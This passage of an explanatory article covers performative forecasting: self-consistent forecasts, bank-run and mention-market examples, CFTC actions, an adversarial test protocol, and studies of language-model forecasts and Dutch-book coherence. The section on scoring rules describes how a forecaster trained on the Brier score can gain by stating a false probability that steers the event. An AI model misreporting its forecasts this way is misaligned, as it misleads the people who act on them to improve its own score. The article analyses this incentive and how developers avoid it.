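Suppose a candidate has a 90% chance of winning if nobody publishes a forecast. Publishing a forecast of 90% lowers that chance to about 64%. The self-consistent forecast, which equals the candidate's chance of winning after it is published, is about 78%.

There can also be several self-consistent forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, while depositors read the prediction before deciding whether to withdraw their money. They choose

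$$f(p)=p-\tfrac32\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

so 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. A newspaper that always says 10% is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that always says 90%, although the second one ruins many more banks. Calibration can't tell them apart.

The middle value, 60%, is also unstable. After a forecast of 61% the chance is about 61.2%, and after 59% it is about 58.8%. A newspaper that kept replacing its forecast with the latest frequency would therefore move towards 90% if it started above 60%, and towards 10% if it started below.

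### Scores that reward a wrong forecast

A proper score such as the Brier score rewards honesty when the forecast doesn't influence the event. When it does, the Forecaster may get a better score by making the event easier to predict.

Suppose that a product sells out with chance f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p after the shop publishes p. The self-consistent forecast is 40%. The expected Brier score of a forecast p is

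$$f(p)(1-p)^2+\bigl(1-f(p)\bigr)p^2=0.2+0.1p$$

which is lowest at p = 0. A Forecaster who says 40% is right and scores 0.24, while one who says 0% is wrong by 20 percentage points and scores 0.20. The false forecast adds 0.04 to the calibration part of the score, but it discourages buyers and so reduces the refinement from 0.24 to 0.16.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper score avoids this problem for every f, even when f dampens the forecast's influence enough to leave only one self-consistent value. They also show that the problem is typical. If one draws f at random from a suitably smooth distribution, with probability one no self-consistent forecast strictly between the extremes gets the best score.

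For yes-or-no events one can write the expected score of a forecast p, when the event has chance q, as G(p) + g(p)(q − p), where G is a convex function, g is its slope and higher scores are better. Setting q = f(p) and looking for the highest score gives

$$p-f(p)=f'(p)\,\frac{g(p)}{g'(p)}$$

unless the best forecast is 0 or 1. For the Brier score the right side is f′(p)(p − ½). With the supplier, whose f has a slope of −0.5, the best-scoring forecast is 42.5%, and 38.75% of deliveries are then late. The error is small because the forecast is close to one half.

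The formula also suggests that choosing a score whose slope g changes quickly relative to g's size would shrink the gap. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no events, given a limit on how strongly the forecast influences them, some scores bring the best forecast as close to self-consistency as one likes. If g(p) = e^{20p} and f never has a slope steeper than 0.5, the gap is at most 2.5 percentage points. But this score penalizes a small error near 100% about 485 million times as heavily as the same error near 0%, so it would be hard to use. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that no such scores exist for more than two outcomes.

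A developer can avoid the incentive by treating past outcomes as given instead of rewarding the model for its influence on them. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, in their setting, repeated retraining, no-regret learning and prediction markets all lead to self-consistent or nearly self-consistent forecasts. The monthly recalibration in the supplier example, which approaches 40%, is one such method. Afifi and colleagues trained on events that had resolved before the model answered, so the model could not influence them. The Brier score becomes a risky training target once rewards depend on live forecasts that people read.

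### Markets on what a speaker will say

Some prediction markets let people bet on whether a speaker will use a particular word, for instance on a company's quarterly earnings call. The price in these "mention markets" is a public forecast, and the speaker can see it and control the outcome, as in the leaked protocol.

On 30 October 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended such a call by saying he had been following the prediction market on it. He then read out words that people had bet on, "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking, and Web3". According to ReadWrite's *Coinbase CEO pokes fun at prediction markets, but exposes a serious issue* (2025), the market was worth $84,000. Armstrong called the remark spontaneous, and Coinbase said its rules bar employees from betting on the company.

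Armstrong controlled the outcome, but he wasn't an adversary in the sense of the Oakes–Dawid argument. If a speaker reads out every listed word, f(p) is 1 at any price, so a forecast of 100% is self-consistent. Anyone who knew his plan could have predicted the words perfectly.

A speaker who bets in secret is more dangerous. At a price of 0.2, a ticket on a word earns him 0.8 if he says it, while a ticket against it earns only 0.2 if he avoids it. At a price of 0.8, the figures are reversed. As long as his bets don't move the price much, he earns the most per ticket by bringing about whichever outcome is priced as less likely. The profit motive alone therefore leads him to contradict every forecast, as the theoretical adversary does.

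In the best-documented betting scandal in these markets, Gabriel Perez, a White House teleprompter operator, traded between December 2025 and February 2026 on what President Trump would say. Coin Insider's *CFTC Orders Kalshi to Suspend Trump Mention Markets* (2026) reports that Perez used confidential information about prepared remarks, and that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of these markets, ordered him to give up $107,539 in profits and pay a $65,000 penalty. His trades cost other bettors money, but he didn't choose the words to make the market's forecasts wrong.

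CFTC staff responded to both risks in an advisory of 22 September 2026. National Law Review's *Don’t Mention It… The CFTC Places New Guardrails on Mention Markets* explains that staff may now presume such contracts are easy to manipulate, and that exchanges have to show otherwise. One example in the advisory is a podcast host with a catchphrase. The host can say it on demand, and audience members can get the host to say it by sending in a question or paying for an on-air mention. An opponent may therefore control an outcome that depends on someone else's conduct.

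Kalshi removed its sports mention markets in August. Their monthly trading volume was $90 million, according to a source in CBS News' *Kalshi pauses Trump "mention markets" in response to CFTC order*. On 13 November the CFTC ordered Kalshi to halt contracts on Trump's words as well. Engadget's *CFTC tells Kalshi to stop letting people bet on Trump's speeches* reports that the order opened a proceeding on whether Kalshi had falsely certified that these contracts comply with the law. Kalshi complied, though its chief executive opposed the pause.

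In *Forecasting Future Language*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) measured GPT-5.1's forecasts in these markets, using 856 questions about the words companies would use on earnings calls between April and December 2025. The model answered as of seven days before each call. One of the researchers works at Kalshi.

| Forecast | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, question only | 0.264 | 0.199 |
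| GPT-5.1 with news and the previous call's transcript | 0.199 | 0.093 |
| GPT-5.1 asked to revise the market price using these texts | 0.147 | 0.051 |
| Market price | 0.140 | 0.065 |
| 70% market price, 30% revised forecast | 0.139 | 0.067 |

The revised forecasts were slightly better calibrated than the market, but their Brier score was worse. Combining the two gave the best score, but only by 0.001, which is too small to matter. Kim and colleagues ran the test on historical data, so the speakers never saw GPT-5.1's forecasts, though they might have reacted to the market price. The results could have been different if someone had published the model's forecasts before the calls.

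### A test protocol

Nobody can make real deliveries or speeches follow an adversary's rule for a thousand rounds, so the test needs an artificial event, such as whether the next symbol in a sequence will be a 1. Each round could go as follows:

1. A program sends the model a prompt with the question and the record of all earlier forecasts and outcomes.
2. The model states a probability. The program rounds it to a fixed grid, attaches a long random string, and publishes a time-stamped hash of the two, which is a short code that anyone can compute from them but nobody can feasibly reverse.
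3. A second program fixes the outcome.
4. The first program reveals the forecast and the random string, so that anyone can recompute the hash and check that the forecast hasn't changed.

Without the random string, an opponent could compute the hash of each of the 101 whole percentages and see which one matches. The time stamp matters most if the test also includes real events, because it proves the forecast came before the outcome.

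The prompt stays the same in every arm of the test, and only the rule in step 3 differs:

- **Fixed outcomes.** The program stores the whole sequence before the first round. Some sequences should have a pattern, such as alternating 0s and 1s, and others a sudden change, such as 500 zeros followed by 500 ones.
- **Random outcomes.** The program tosses a fair coin, or draws each outcome with a chance that the prompt allows the model to work out.
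- **Simultaneous adversary.** The opponent knows the record and may put the same prompt to the model as often as it likes, but it doesn't see the answer that counts. It could collect 50 answers, and choose 1 if their average is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise.
- **Leaked adversary.** The opponent sees the forecast and contradicts it.

The simultaneous adversary takes the most computation, since it needs 50 extra answers per round, or 50,000 over 1,000 rounds. It also tests whether the model's answers vary enough to keep the adversary from predicting the next one. If the test also covers a recalibrator, the adversary should know the recalibrator's accounts and the probabilities it uses in its random draw, but not the result of the draw.

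Comparing the model with simple algorithms shows how much of a result is due to the model. A constant forecast of 0.5 and Laplace's rule need no tuning. Foster and Hart's two-point algorithm is the natural baseline for the simultaneous arm, and Almost-One-Step-Ahead is the natural baseline for the leaked arm. All of them should use the same grid as the model where possible, because Laplace's rule without rounding has a large ordinary calibration error even on fair coin tosses.

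The table gives reference values for 1,000 rounds. The first row is an average over many runs, and the other rows are deterministic results of the rules. The smooth error and the ordinary error are both totals here.

| Forecaster | Outcomes | Ordinary error | Smooth error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.5 | Fair coin | 12.6 | 12.6 | 0.250 |
| Constant 0.5 | Simultaneous adversary | 500 | 500 | 0.250 |
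| Constant 0.5 | Leaked adversary | 500 | 500 | 0.250 |
| Laplace's rule, unrounded | Leaked adversary | 501.5 | 2.2 | 0.252 |
| Almost-One-Step-Ahead, steps of 1/32 | Leaked adversary | 515.6 | 23.4 | 0.266 |

Over 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the total error of a constant forecast of 0.5 is the difference between the number of heads and 500, which averages 12.6. Against the leaked adversary, every outcome is 0, so the same forecast is too high by 0.5 each time and its total error is 500.

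An ordinary error of 500 in the leaked arm doesn't count against a language model, because no Forecaster can get below 500 against an opponent who contradicts every announced number, however well it understands that opponent. The Forecaster's Brier score can't fall below 0.25 either. This error isn't proof of poor calibration, since it only reflects the opponent's access to the forecast.

The same error of 500 does count against a model in the simultaneous arm. By Hart's bound, a Forecaster with ten forecast values can keep its expected error to 100 over 1,000 rounds if it randomizes well. The opponent still beats a constant forecast in this arm, because it doesn't need to see a forecast that never changes. A model whose answers are predictable will have an error closer to 500 than to 100.

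In the leaked arm, the smooth error is the informative measure because it distinguishes the constant forecast, which stays at 0.5 while the event does not occur, from Laplace's rule, whose forecasts approach the actual frequency. Laplace's rule also does better than Almost-One-Step-Ahead against this opponent. But it has no worst-case guarantee and does badly on 500 zeros followed by 500 ones, whereas the calibration distance of Almost-One-Step-Ahead with this grid stays below 65 on every sequence.

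A model can do well on one measure for a poor reason, as the constant forecast does on alternating outcomes, so a tester should report the measures together. Betting capital, tracked round by round, also shows when the forecasts went wrong. If every outcome is zero, a Skeptic who bets against the constant forecast as if the chance were 0.4 has a capital of more than 20 after 17 rounds. The tester has to fix the Skeptic's strategy beforehand, and in the leaked arm the Skeptic's stakes must vary continuously with the forecast.

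For users who act when a forecast crosses a cutoff, one could add the step calibration error from *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025). For each cutoff, it sums outcome minus forecast over the rounds with forecasts at or below that cutoff, then takes the largest sum. The paper adapts Hart's argument to show that a randomizing Forecaster can keep this error to order √(T log T) under the simultaneous protocol.

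Chance alone can produce a sizeable error in a single run. The constant forecast's error on fair coin tosses exceeds 31 in about one run in twenty. A Forecaster that spreads 1,000 rounds evenly over ten values and states the correct chance every time has an expected error of up to about 40. A model with an error of 35 in the random arm may therefore be perfectly calibrated.

### Experiments with adaptive opponents

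No published study appears to have run this full game on a language model, with an opponent who picks outcomes to make the model's stated probabilities miscalibrated. The closest experiment, in *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026), tested how well models forecast an opponent that adapts to them.

The models played hide-and-seek, in which both players choose one of two actions at the same time. The seeker wins a point if the actions match and loses one if they differ, and the hider scores the opposite. Some opponents followed simple habits, such as repeating an action that had just won. Others tried to predict the model's choices. The simplest, ToM0, learns how often the model chooses each action. ToM1 assumes the model learns the way ToM0 does, and ToM2 assumes it reasons the way ToM1 does.

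The models often lost to ToM2. Qwen2.5-72B lost 50-round matches by an average of 13 points as seeker and 16 as hider, so ToM2 won 63% and 66% of the rounds. An opponent can gain this much only if the model's choices are partly predictable. That fits the evidence that language models randomize badly, and it suggests that a simultaneous adversary could easily exploit a model's unaided forecasts.

Xie and colleagues then asked the models for the probability that the opponent would choose a given action. The opponents are programs, so their true probabilities are known in every round, unlike those of real events. GPT-5.4 forecast 216 decisions from the record of earlier rounds, without being told what kind of opponent it faced. Its mean squared error against the true probabilities was 0.064, a typical miss of about 25 percentage points. When it also had to report what the opponent expected of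 the other player, the error was 0.059, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A small model trained specifically on such games had an error of 0.019 from the same information, so the record contained more useful information than GPT-5.4 extracted.

The main difficulty was working out the opponent's beliefs. On 54 other decisions, Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the opponent's actual expectation instead of the model's own guess. The error fell from 0.043 to 0.015, and GPT-5.4 chose the better action in 96% of decisions, up from 67%.

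After training, Qwen2.5-7B played much better against ToM2, but its confidence in the opponent's next action still had an error of 0.131 on a small test, compared with 0.052 for a constant forecast of 0.5. Better play doesn't require good probabilities, because every forecast on the same side of 0.5 leads to the same action. Training directly on the opponent's probabilities reduced the error from 0.081 to 0.010 on another test when the prompt described the opponent's type and settings. On a new set of matches, removing that description raised the trained model's error from 0.012 to 0.052.

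These results are more about knowledge of the opponent than about calibration. In the forecasting tests, the model read records of finished games, so its forecasts couldn't affect what happened next. In live play, the opponents saw the model's actions but not its stated probabilities, and they played for points rather than to make its forecasts miscalibrated. A Forecaster can also be calibrated without understanding its opponent, as the two-point algorithm is. No one has measured how a language model's calibration error would develop over hundreds of rounds against an opponent trying to increase it.

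### Coherence tests, which need no outcomes

If a model gives both an event and its opposite a 60% probability, we can tell before the outcome is known that at least one of the probabilities is wrong. An opponent can profit without predicting or influencing the outcome. If it sells a bet on each for 0.6, with a payout of 1 for the winning bet, it collects 1.2 and pays out 1. A set of bets that guarantees a profit whatever happens is called a Dutch book. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities are coherent exactly when no Dutch book can be made against them.

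Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turn this into a measure. They ask a model for the probabilities p_i of several related events and list every possible combined result j. Let M_ij be 1 if event i happens in result j, and 0 if it doesn't. The measure is the largest profit that a bettor with stakes b_i can guarantee when the stakes, made positive, add up to at most 1:

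$$\max_{\sum_i|b_i|\le 1}\ \min_j\ \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i)$$

It equals the smallest adjustment that would make the probabilities coherent, measured by the largest change to any one of them. In one example, a model gave a stock return a 40% chance of falling in one range, 38.33% in the next, and 81.67% in the two ranges together. The parts add up to only 78.33%. A bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each part and sells a third of a ticket on the whole makes a sure profit of about 0.011.

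Because the stakes are limited, the measure is a matter of degree. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) also searches for Dutch books but treats them as a yes-or-no diagnostic, because a bettor who finds one can multiply the profit by raising all the stakes. That reasoning is correct when stakes are unlimited, but a yes-or-no test would treat a rounding error the same as a gap of 20 percentage points.

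Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models 14 questions about a stock's next-day return on each of 100 occasions. They put each question in a separate session, as if different users had asked. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. However, some models may have seen the returns in training, which would affect their Brier scores.

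Andrews and Sarkar also varied the questions they gave GPT-OSS-120B. Adding questions about two stocks at once made the answers less coherent. Putting all 14 questions in one prompt removed almost all of the incoherence, so the model can give coherent answers when related questions appear together. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt increased incoherence. It rose sharply when the user claimed to know little about forecasting but added that "my gut says the probability is around 70%", and it also rose when the user mentioned having had coffee. The largest of these increases were about tenfold.

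Averaging repeated answers helped little because 95% of the answers were identical in all five repetitions, even though the sampling settings allowed variation. An opponent who can run GPT-OSS-120B on the same prompt could therefore usually predict its forecast, which makes the simultaneous protocol almost the same as the leaked one.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used ten logical rules on questions about real events, with models from 2024. One rule requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 1, and another concerns conditional probabilities. Their measure is the profit a bettor could guarantee against a market maker whose prices follow a logarithmic rule. If the model gives a to the event and b to its opposite, the profit is

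$$-2\ln\Bigl(\sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{(1-a)\,b}\Bigr)$$

Answers of 50% and 60% give a score of about 0.010, the threshold Paleka and colleagues use for failing a check. Answers of 89% and 1% also have a sum ten percentage points away from 100%, but they give 0.057 because the logarithmic rule penalizes errors near 0 and 1 more heavily. Andrews and Sarkar's measure would rate the two pairs as equally incoherent.

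More consistent models again tended to be more accurate. With one version of the inconsistency measure, the correlation between average inconsistency and Brier score was 0.85 on questions from forecasting sites. With another version, it was 0.49 on questions generated from news articles. The correlation was above 0.9 for some rules, including the one on conditional probabilities. These figures exclude models that scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

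More consistent models tend to be more accurate, but making a model more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that queries a model on several related questions and adjusts the answers until a bettor can no longer profit from their inconsistencies. The forecaster became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not on other rules, and its forecasts didn't improve. The correlation probably arises because stronger models are better at both consistency and forecasting. Consistency tests are therefore useful for comparing models on questions that won't resolve for years, such as those in the 3,000 checks on events up to 2028 that Paleka and colleagues published. If developers train models for consistency, however, the tests may no longer be useful for this comparison.

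A coherence check doesn't test whether forecasts match outcomes. As Andrews and Sarkar point out, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. Laplace's rule is also coherent, although the leaked adversary defeats it. The check also doesn't show whether a forecast accounts for people's reactions to it. A model that gives a late delivery a 60% probability and an on-time delivery 40% passes, and it still passes after the company publishes the forecast and the supplier reacts.
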